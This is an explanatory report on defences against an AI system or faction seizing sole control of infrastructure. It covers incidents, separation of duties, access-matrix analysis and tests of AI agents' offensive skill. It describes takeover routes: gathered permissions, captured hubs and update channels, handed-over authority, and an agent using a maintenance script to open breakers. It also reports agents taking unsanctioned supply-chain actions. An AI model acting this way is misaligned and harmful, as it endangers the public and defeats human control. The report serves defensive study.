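# Preventing One AI System or Faction from Taking Sole Control of Weapons and Critical Infrastructure

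## What sole control means and which security ideas oppose it

Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water and communications whose failure would endanger public safety, the economy or national security. Operators run most of it through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers and turbines. Armed forces also send many of their orders over computer networks. Operators are now bringing AI into their control rooms. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift in power-grid software from models that only forecast and optimise to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools. These agents look up grid documents, call engineering programs and coordinate multi-step work.

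One AI system, or a few people commanding one, might take over a network that millions of people depend on. Many of the designs that guard against this are older than modern AI and come from computer security, the handling of nuclear weapons and the organisation of armies.

One party has sole control of a network or force when its orders take effect (command), nobody else can give or block orders (exclusion), and its control survives attempts to end it (resistance to removal). An electricity company does not have sole control of its grid in this sense, even if no other company operates it, because its staff can refuse an instruction and a regulator or court can overrule its managers.

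### Why a blackout is not control

Security engineers already have separate names for the parts of sole control. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps public catalogues of what attackers do to industrial systems. MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) includes the case of a student in the Polish city of Łódź who switched tram tracks with a remote controller. Four trams derailed and twelve people were hurt, but the student never ran the tram system. MITRE D3FEND's *Denial of Control* describes operators being temporarily unable to reach their equipment, though the process may continue without them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of Control* (2020) describes a sustained loss, in which operators cannot issue any commands even after the interference has stopped. This is serious but still differs from sole control, because wrecked equipment may not respond to anyone's commands.

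The attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015 had two of the three parts of sole control, command and exclusion. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They opened breakers at at least 27 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers, and locked the operators out of their own workstations. They also ruined communication devices at the substations, so an operator who recovered a workstation still could not close the breakers from it. Their control lasted a few hours, because crews switched to manual operation and restored power.

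The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 achieved exclusion but almost none of the rest of sole control. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the country's computer emergency team, lists more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant heating almost half a million customers among the targets. The attackers damaged controllers at the farms' grid connections, so the distribution operator could no longer reach the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating. At the heating plant, security software blocked the destructive program. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) added a second heat and power plant to the list of targets and described the aim as purely destructive. CERT Polska compared the attackers to arsonists, who destroy property without gaining control of it.

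In the summer of 2026, intruders changed passwords and network addresses on controllers at American water utilities, leaving the utilities unable to monitor or control their systems. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by the end of July, and CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* put the number at a dozen or more. In several cases the intruders could reach pumps and valves. Clayton County in Georgia lost water pressure and told residents to boil their water, then restored service within hours. Other utilities also recovered quickly, often by taking their systems offline and working by hand. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, advised operators to keep a clean copy of each controller's software in case a changed password locked them out.

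In Ukraine and in the American water systems, the attackers shut operators out but could not resist removal, because the operators could work without the captured computers. Excluding others is much easier than keeping control. That could change if utilities stop keeping the crews and skills needed to run the systems by hand.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines "control" more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, such as a long blackout, without any AI gaining it. The broader definition is useful for asking what people stand to lose, but the narrower one is better for judging safeguards against a takeover, since a backup generator helps in a blackout but does little against a party that controls the grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki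 and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that showing AI can badly disrupt a society falls well short of showing that people would permanently lose their say in its future.

Sole control of one grid is also far smaller in scope than a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be one. The main danger he sees is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

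### An AI system or a faction

An AI system pursuing its own ends might try to take sole control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which covers detecting such systems from public information, describes a "power-seeking agent" that escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, money, energy or physical infrastructure in ways that lead to significant harm. A faction might also try, meaning a small group acting together to gain control they have no legitimate claim to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let such a group, or even one person, stage a coup without the many human supporters that coups have always needed.

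People can also lose control without anyone taking it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as when people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it. Losing those skills removes the manual fallback that ended the Ukrainian blackout, which would make a later seizure easier to sustain.

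The same defences apply to an AI system and a faction because both must get commands to the equipment. A circuit breaker opens when it receives a valid command, no matter who or what wrote it. Limiting what one account can do, or requiring a second party's approval, therefore works without anyone first establishing a motive.

Motive can be very hard to establish. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant. An adversary tampers with a document source or model update the assistant relies on. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally correct, and a tired control-room operator under time pressure accepts it. To the control room, this looks the same as an assistant that has gone wrong on its own. One kind of takeover can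 also lead to the other. Forethought notes that a group might seize power in a coup using AI systems that only appear loyal, then lose it when those systems take power themselves.

The defences differ in how well they work against an AI system and against a faction. Members of a faction may have real authority. A minister or chief executive can order staff to switch off a safeguard, and two conspirators can fill both posts under a two-person rule. An AI system holds no office, but it may run as many copies at once and act faster than people can follow. Making AI systems reliably do what their owners want would help against a takeover by an AI system but could increase the danger from a faction, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, harmful human use may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

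### A grid with twelve substations

In an invented example, a regional grid has 12 substations, where transformers change the voltage and breakers connect or disconnect lines. Operators control all 12 remotely from one control centre. One server sends software updates to the control centre and to the equipment in every substation. One AI agent helps the operators read alarms and plan switching.

Sole control of this grid means commanding at least 9 of the 12 substations while locking the operators out. An intruder who destroys the equipment at all 12 blacks out the region but has no working substations to command. An intruder who commands 10 for an afternoon also lacks sole control if crews can drive out and work the breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. The threshold of nine is a convention, since some substations on a real grid matter far more than others, but it gives the defenders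 a definite target. If they keep command of any four, the intruder can have at most eight.

As described, the grid is badly exposed. The control centre and the update server can each reach all 12 substations. The AI agent's reach depends entirely on the permissions its operators have given it.

### Two keys, and what can go wrong with them

The central idea for protecting such a grid is separation of privilege, one of eight design principles for secure computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. The principle is that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people both give the correct command. When different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception,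 or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock.

Two working rules apply this idea in somewhat different ways. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one party can complete it alone: on the example grid, one engineer prepares a software update and another releases it. The NIST text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that whoever administers access should not also administer the audit records, or an abuser could grant a permission and then erase the trace. (NIST is the US standards agency.)

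Dual authorization requires two authorised parties to approve the same action before it happens. When both parties are people, this is called the two-person rule. NIST's *dual authorization* definition also requires each person to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so a second operator who approves every request without understanding it does not meet the standard. G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53* page, which reprints the NIST control, advises rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also warns organisations to weigh the risk of requiring dual authorization where public safety needs an immediate response. A breaker that must open within a fraction of a second to protect a transformer, for example, cannot wait for a second approval.

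Least privilege is the rule that each user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. An AI agent that drafts switching plans needs to read the position of every breaker but does not need to open any. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that besides listing current permissions, one must also ask who can change the list and who can change the rules for changing it. On the example grid, these questions apply to the update server, because an account that cannot command any breaker but can replace the software that checks commands may in effect command them all.

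Segmentation divides a network into zones with controlled crossings, so that entry to one zone does not give entry to all of them. SANS and E-ISAC give a simple example with two operator workstations, one limited to the eastern breakers and the other to the western ones. An intruder at either workstation would control half the system. On a grid of 12 substations, that would be six, which is three fewer than sole control requires.

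All of these measures depend on their parts failing independently. A common-mode failure is one cause that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose each of two keyholders has a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that both are compromised in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both keyholders also use a login system with a 1 in 200 chance of failing in a way that exposes them both, the total rises to about 1 in 196. That is roughly fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the login system. Adding a third keyholder on the same system would barely change the figure. For the same reason, MITRE ATT&CK recommends that emergency communication channels use different technologies from the main ones.

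### Copies of one model count once

AI makes common-mode failure harder to see. Computer systems keep accounts by "principal", which Saltzer and Schroeder define as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. An operator could give 12 copies of one AI model separate accounts, one per substation. The access records would list 12 principals, but all 12 would run on the same model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Every copy would therefore have the same flaws and any secret loyalty (a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person's or group's interests). Anyone who can alter the weights can alter all 12 copies at once. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, and advises governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers.

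Copies of one model count as one party in determining who holds control. If one copy proposes opening a breaker and another approves it, only one party has authorized the action.

A fair objection to the rule is that copies given different instructions or information can disagree, and a second copy may well catch a slip that the first one made. Copies are therefore useful for checking ordinary work, but they give no assurance against a cause of failure that they all share. The rule is deliberately pessimistic because a taker will look for such a cause.

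One party may still control both keys even when different models hold them. Thapa and colleagues include training data, cloud providers, hardware and update channels in the AI supply chain, and note that a compromise there can create common-mode risk across otherwise independent organisations. If two models from rival companies both received updates through the example grid's one server, whoever controlled that server would have a way to get both keys.

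## How one system could come to control a network, and how far AI agents get today

An AI system or faction could take control of nine of the twelve substations on the example grid without breaking into each one. It could gather permissions one account at a time, take over a hub that controls many devices or the channel that updates their software, receive authority from the grid's owners, or combine these routes. Laboratory tests show how well AI agents break in, but they show much less about what happens after owners give an agent authority.

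### Gathering permissions

Suppose the grid's AI agent can only read breaker positions. An engineer connects it to the maintenance schedule to save some typing. A project team then gives it remote control of four substations for a trial, and another team adds six more the following year. Nobody removes the old permissions when the trials end, so the agent can now command ten substations, even though each grant looked reasonable to the person who made it. An intruder gains permissions faster, and without anyone granting them, by using each captured account to reach the next.

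Administrator accounts matter most, because their holders can create other accounts and change what those accounts may do. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen, describes a test of 18 American and Chinese models against an office network. The testers scored each model from the network's logs and ignored any claims of success in the model's output. All but one of the models got in, and four gained full control. When the testers supplied one stolen employee login, Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with a restricted release, gained administrator control in every attempt. It was also the only model to succeed from outside with no login.

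An attacker could probably build a more capable system than the ranking indicates. The testers ran the models without supporting software, and Booz Allen found that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet, came close to Mythos once it had software that supplied tools, memory and feedback.

Administrator control of an electricity company's office network gives access to the drawings, messages and passwords of the people who can open breakers, but it is not enough on its own to open one.

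### Capturing a hub

The control centre is the example grid's hub because it commands all 12 substations. Suppose an intruder has an even chance of capturing any one substation directly, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of success and failure, 299 (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) include the nine or more successes needed to reach the threshold, so the intruder has about a 7% chance of reaching it. An intruder with the same even chance of capturing the control centre would have a 50% chance of commanding all 12 substations.

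Some real hubs are outside the utilities that depend on them. A solar inverter turns the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and many manufacturers can monitor, adjust and update their inverters over the internet. In a 2025 study for SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's association, the consultancy DNV found that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts of generating capacity could have significant implications for Europe's grid. More than a dozen manufacturers each controlled well over that amount. An intruder inside one manufacturer's systems could therefore disturb the grid without breaking into any electricity company's systems.

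Controlling the inverters would still fall short of sole control of the grid. Grid operators would still control their lines and substations, and the other power plants they normally direct. A party that controlled the inverters could cause a serious disturbance, and perhaps threaten one, but it could not run the grid.

Suppliers can also be hubs. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that engineering firms, equipment vendors and system integrators often have trusted access to many industrial sites, so an attacker who compromises one supplier can gain leverage over dozens of infrastructure owners.

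### Capturing the update channel

Whoever captures the example grid's update server could put altered software in all 12 substations and the control centre. The operators might notice nothing until the equipment stopped responding to them. Digital signatures on updates make this harder, unless the intruder also captures the signing key.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 showed how many computers a single update can disable. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs with deep access to its customers' computers. The company sent out a faulty update by mistake and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

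The CrowdStrike failure is good evidence of how widely update channels reach, but only weak evidence that someone could use them to take control. No attacker was involved, and nobody gained control of the affected machines. A party seeking sole control would need an update that kept the machines working while changing who controlled them, which is much harder to build and test than one that breaks them.

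AI agents have sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it trusts, without permission. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Both cases weaken the assumption that an agent will use an update channel only when a person tells it to, though neither involved an agent trying to take over infrastructure.

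### Being handed authority

An AI system may gain control of a network without breaking in, if the company that runs the network gradually hands control over. Suppose the example grid's agent has drafted switching plans for two years, and the operators have approved nearly all of them unchanged. The company is short of night staff, so it lets the agent open breakers by itself during storms. This works well, so the company extends the arrangement to every night, then to every day. A few years later, the company closes the depot whose crews could work the breakers by hand.

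The agent now commands all 12 substations. It does not yet have sole control because the managers can still withdraw its authority, though doing so has become expensive and slow. If the agent or someone directing it locked the operators out, the company would have no crews to send to the substations. A faction would also benefit from this arrangement. A chief executive who can rewrite the agent's instructions gains control of everything the company has handed to the agent and no longer needs control-room staff to cooperate.

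Fast attacks give owners a reason to hand authority to AI agents. Booz Allen argues that defenders working at human speed will lose to attackers working at machine speed, and recommends letting trusted AI agents take limited defensive actions, such as patching exposed weaknesses automatically, with appropriate human oversight. This is sensible advice for an internet-facing web server, but on a grid, an agent that can patch every substation has the same reach as the update server. How much control the owners have given up then depends on whether the limits hold when the agent, or someone who has captured it, tries to exceed them.

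### AI agents in a model factory

The most direct evidence about industrial equipment comes from a second Booz Allen test, published on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, built to resemble a manufacturing plant. The laboratory had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, and its network had the layered zones of a working factory.

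The testers used two frontier models, which they did not name. They gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication, the models needed human approval before exploiting any weakness or doing anything with a physical effect.

The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get through the outer defences and start acting in the control zone. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator access to it and moved it. The models also recovered from mistakes. One altered the wrong version of the operators' display, worked out why nothing had changed, and took over the screens in the control room.

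The finding most relevant to sole control concerns a gateway, a computer that passes information and commands between the operators' software and the equipment. The gateway held live, already approved connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so by capturing it the model could reach all 14 at once. The model could then send commands to the controllers while the operators' screens showed false readings. Operators who believe the plant is running normally have no reason to switch to manual operation, the response that ended the Ukrainian blackout, so false readings could delay that switch.

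Firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers slowed the models, blocked some of their actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller did not accept a stop command at first, and a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. The models often found ways around these defences. Infocom reports that they also became harder to detect once they were working through connections the plant already trusted.

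Substation equipment on a grid has a local-control setting much like the motor's. Once crews switch it on, remote commands have no effect until somebody travels there to change it back. This blocks an AI agent or a captured control centre, but it also blocks the legitimate operators, so a company could not leave all 12 substations in that state for long.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in results like these, because in September it launched a product for defending against AI attackers alongside its report on the 18 models (Booz Allen, 2026). The firm called the factory results preliminary and said that the effects at a real plant would depend on its design, equipment and mechanical safeguards, and on how much access the attacker had. The findings are also limited because the test measured what the models could do when people had told them to attack and approved the dangerous steps,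 not whether a model would take those steps of its own accord.

### Plans on paper and an attack on a real water utility

Frenos, another cybersecurity company, tested planning on a much larger scale. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests of ten models: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The three best models produced workable plans against water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts.

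The other models did far worse. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports rates of 17.9% to 31.9% for three more models that Frenos considered frontier models. The best foreign open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) reached 36.2%, and the best American one reached 5.2%. Because Frenos withheld the models' names, outsiders cannot tell whether the gaps come from ability, safeguards or something else.

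A workable plan also falls far short of a successful attack. Frenos gave the models information about their targets, and the models did not attack any real infrastructure. Some plans left out critical steps or relied on access the attacker would not have had. But Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software could have raised the scores. The study suggests only that the best models can do much of the specialist thinking needed to attack industrial equipment once somebody has supplied the facts about the site.

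An intrusion in Mexico shows how AI can identify industrial targets for an attacker who apparently knows little about them. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown adversary broke into several Mexican government organisations, using Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models for analysis. One victim was the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 files from the campaign for its report *AI in the Breach* and found no sign that the adversary had set out to attack industrial equipment or knew much about it. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a gateway to the industrial side as a valuable target and looked for ways in. It failed to get through, and Dragos saw no evidence that the adversary ever reached the control systems.

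The model pointed its user towards a hub the user had not been looking for. Dragos says it did this within hours of gaining access to the office network, where a person would usually need considerably longer. The company also cautions against alarm. It found nothing new in the methods and says it had not yet seen real attackers use AI to compromise infrastructure autonomously.

Later attacks in Britain look similar. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at low cost.

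### Eight months of results from the AI Security Institute

AISI measures AI models' attack ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other, called Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems, so its skill with industrial equipment was largely untested. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10.

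The newest result comes from a harder corporate network called Zero Energy, which the institute built with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. The models tested began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of its research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

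The runs were cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real, well-run network in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and a setup error let them start closer to the protected systems than the designers intended. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. The range also contained no industrial equipment, so for a utility it represents the office network that an intruder might have to cross to reach that equipment.

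Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warning that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Haigh also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British corporate networks on their own, and he expected openly downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027. After that, withholding the strongest models would do little to keep these abilities from attackers.

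### From one site to a national network

Attacks on single sites have so far had limited effects. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a British power plant that shut down for four days in the summer of 2026 after an intrusion, without affecting the country's wider electricity supply. During attacks on American water utilities, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in those systems, though as of October nobody had publicly attributed the attacks to AI.

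A national network is harder to take partly because a country has thousands of substations, pumping stations and power plants, with different owners and equipment of different ages. But this protection weakens when attempts are cheap enough to repeat. In the earlier calculation, an intruder with one attempt at each substation and a 50% chance of success each time had a 7% chance of capturing at least nine of the 12. With three independent attempts at each, the chance of capturing a given substation rises to 87.5%, and the chance of capturing at least nine rises to about 95%. At $168 a run, a hundred attempts would cost less than $17,000.

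The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts. On a real grid, the first attempt that somebody notices might lead the company to change passwords, disconnect remote access and warn its neighbours. Much therefore depends on how well AI agents perform against alert defenders, which the tests barely measure. Zero Energy had no defenders, and in the Booz Allen laboratory people were approving the attacker's steps. The Mexican case is more realistic, and the attempt on the industrial side failed, but one failure by early-2026 models is weak evidence that such attempts will keep failing.

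Holding a network takes different abilities from entering it. The intruder has to balance supply and demand every second and deal with broken equipment, all while the owners' engineers cut cables and replace controllers. If it fails, it causes a blackout and loses the network it was trying to control. None of the tests ran long enough to show whether a model could do this. The longest typical run was under two days, and each run ended when the model reached its objective, which is about when the defenders would start trying to take the network back.

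No past incident has combined wide reach with control of the equipment. The CrowdStrike update reached millions of machines but gave no one control of them. The intruders in Ukraine controlled breakers at 27 or more substations, but only for hours. A party could achieve both by capturing a shared hub or update channel, keeping the equipment working and deceiving the operators for long enough. In laboratories, AI agents have carried out parts of this at the scale of one plant or one company.

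An AI system that the owners had put in charge of the network would start from a much stronger position than one that had broken in. It would already know how to run the network, its commands would raise no alarm, and engineers would be maintaining its servers instead of trying to remove it. For a national network, this seems a more plausible path to lasting control, at least while crews can still work the equipment by hand. This path depends mostly on what permissions the owners grant.

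## Limiting what one AI agent is permitted to do

Least privilege depends on checking combinations of permissions as well as single ones, because an AI agent could use one permission to gain another. A company that connects an agent to its grid can easily list the agent's permissions, but working out what the agent could do by combining them is much harder.

### The access matrix

Computer scientists set out permissions in an access matrix, a table with a row for each party that can act and a column for each thing it can act on. Each cell lists what that party may do to that thing. Part of the example grid's matrix might look like this:

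| | Breaker positions | Breakers | Maintenance scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | read | open, close | read |
| Maintenance account | read | open, close | run |
| AI agent | read | none | read, edit |

The maintenance account belongs to a program that tests the equipment every night by running scripts, which are short lists of commands that engineers have written. An engineer let the AI agent edit the scripts because the agent is good at finding mistakes in them. The agent is not permitted to open a breaker.

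### A script that another account runs

Suppose the agent adds a line to tonight's script that opens the breakers at all 12 substations. The agent cannot run that line itself, but at 2 a.m. the maintenance account runs the script with its own permissions and the breakers open. The log records this as the maintenance account's action. If the same account also resets the operators' passwords every month, the agent could add another line that locks the operators out. The agent would then have command and exclusion, two of the three parts of sole control, although its row in the matrix would still show no right to open a breaker.

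Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone with fewer rights can trick into misusing its access. An AI agent can be a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission for everything it did.

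To find such chains, an engineer can assume that an agent allowed to edit a script can also do whatever the account that runs the script is allowed to do. The engineer adds these implied rights to the agent's row and repeats the process until no new rights appear. On the example grid, the agent's row then covers all 12 substations.

The company could stop an agent from controlling substations through the maintenance account by removing the agent's right to edit the scripts, or by requiring a second person to approve each changed script before the account runs it. It could also replace the maintenance account with three accounts, each with its own scripts and its own four substations. An agent that can edit one set of scripts would then reach four substations, and an agent that can edit two sets would reach eight, one fewer than the nine needed for sole control.

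### No general test for leaks

An engineer can check a small access matrix by hand. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a computer could check any system. They modeled a system as an access matrix and a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell where it was absent before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every system and every starting matrix, whether a given right can leak.

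Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No procedure can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any such machine. Each square of the tape becomes a user, and the symbol on the square becomes a right that the user holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's current state and position. Each command carries out one move and creates a new user if the machine needs more tape. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state, so a general test for leaks would also decide whether every Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*,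 found two errors elsewhere in the paper but upheld this result.

The result means that no single safety test works for every system. As Harrison and colleagues pointed out, an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe, and general tests exist for some restricted kinds of system. One such test works when no command can create users or objects, though it may take impractically long. Another works when each command makes only one change to the matrix, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

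Other researchers have looked for more useful restrictions. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976 described a system whose safety a computer can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Safety remains undecidable if the only restriction is that rights can't be removed, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes. For a more recent model called next-generation access control, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) showed that the question is very hard in the worst case under mild assumptions. They also gave a method that is much faster than brute force under more realistic assumptions.

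The restriction on creating users matters for AI agents because some can start sub-agents for parts of a task, and each sub-agent adds a row to the matrix. A grid company can keep the problem solvable by forbidding sub-agents and rechecking the matrix whenever a person adds an account. It can also make the check fast by assuming that nobody removes a right. With 5 accounts, 15 objects and 3 kinds of right, the matrix has 225 possible entries. Each useful step fills at least one of them, so the search ends after at most 225 steps. This assumption will sometimes cause a false alarm about a leak that a timely removal would have prevented.

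Before running any such check, someone has to decide which users to trust, because anyone allowed to grant a right can always leak it. Harrison and colleagues suggest first deleting the trustworthy users from the matrix. That works when the concern is an AI agent, but when the concern is a faction, the chief executive and the system administrators have to stay in the matrix because they may belong to that faction.

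### Checking that no few accounts hold everything

Separation of duties also raises the question of how many accounts would have to work together to complete a sensitive task. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) gives the example of a company that buys goods in four steps, from placing the order to authorising payment, and requires at least three people to carry them out. Alice has the warehouse and finance roles, and Bob has the accounting and quality control roles. Together they hold the permissions for all four steps, so the two of them can complete a purchase without a third person, although neither could do so alone.

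Li and colleagues proved that checking such policies is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from the number of possible groups of accounts. A company with 1,000 accounts can confirm that a task needs at least two of them by checking each account separately. Confirming by brute force that the task needs at least six would mean checking more than eight trillion groups of five. A requirement for two or three parties is therefore practical to verify, even in a large company.

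Companies often enforce separation of duties by declaring pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can, for example, both write and approve a script. A computer can quickly check that everyone obeys these exclusions, but Li and colleagues showed that checking whether the exclusions enforce the policy is coNP-complete, even when the policy requires only two people.

They also assumed that holding one permission never implies holding another, but the maintenance script on the example grid is a counterexample. The company therefore has to add the implied permissions to the matrix before it counts accounts. It also has to merge the rows of AI agents that run on the same model, since copies count as one party.

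### Microsoft's agents for cloud networks

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft limits more than 20 AI agents that help run cloud networks across hundreds of data centres. Every request from an agent carries a combined identity, made up of a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and details of the circumstances, such as which fault the agent is investigating. The agent may do only what all three allow. For example, if an engineer may read and change ten devices, and the agent may read 100 devices, including those ten, but change none, the agent can only read the ten.

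The request must then pass five layers of permission, any of which can block it. The last column below shows how this applies to the example grid.

| Layer | Microsoft's example | On the example grid |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to an approved security group | The agent must be on the company's register |
| Tool | May use the service that maps the network, but not the one that reaches devices | May use the breaker-status service, but not the switching service |
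| Function | May look up a device, but not change its settings | May read a breaker's position, but not open it |
| Parameter | May not name any live production system | May name only substations 1 to 4 |
| Circumstances | Only during an active incident, and for at most ten devices | Only during a logged fault, and for at most two breakers |

Agents have read-only access by default and cannot change network devices. When an agent finds a fault that needs a change, it passes the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook makes the change using its own narrow permissions. The riskiest changes need approval from several parties, and agents cannot request them.

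Playbooks prevent an agent from improvising a change, but the agent still has some power if it can choose when and where to use them. On the example grid, a playbook that disconnects one faulty substation is useful when called once, but calling it 12 times causes a blackout. The playbook would need a limit, such as no more than four substations disconnected at once without an operator's consent.

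Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes. The system detected and blocked 47 attempts to gain extra privileges. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their remit, often because the model incorrectly treated those tools as available. Wrongful refusals were rare, at 0.3%. These results suggest that a company can enforce strict limits on its agents every day without making them useless.

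These results are weaker evidence about a determined attacker. Microsoft's own engineers built and evaluated the system, and they describe no organised attempt to defeat it. The count of 47 leaves out any attempts that the system failed to detect. It would also leave out a harmful change that the rules allowed, which is what happens with a confused deputy. The scale is uncertain too, because the paper's abstract mentions thousands of operations a day, while its results table gives 450 a day across all the agents. The playbooks don't obviously explain the difference, since they ran only 1,474 times in the whole measurement period.

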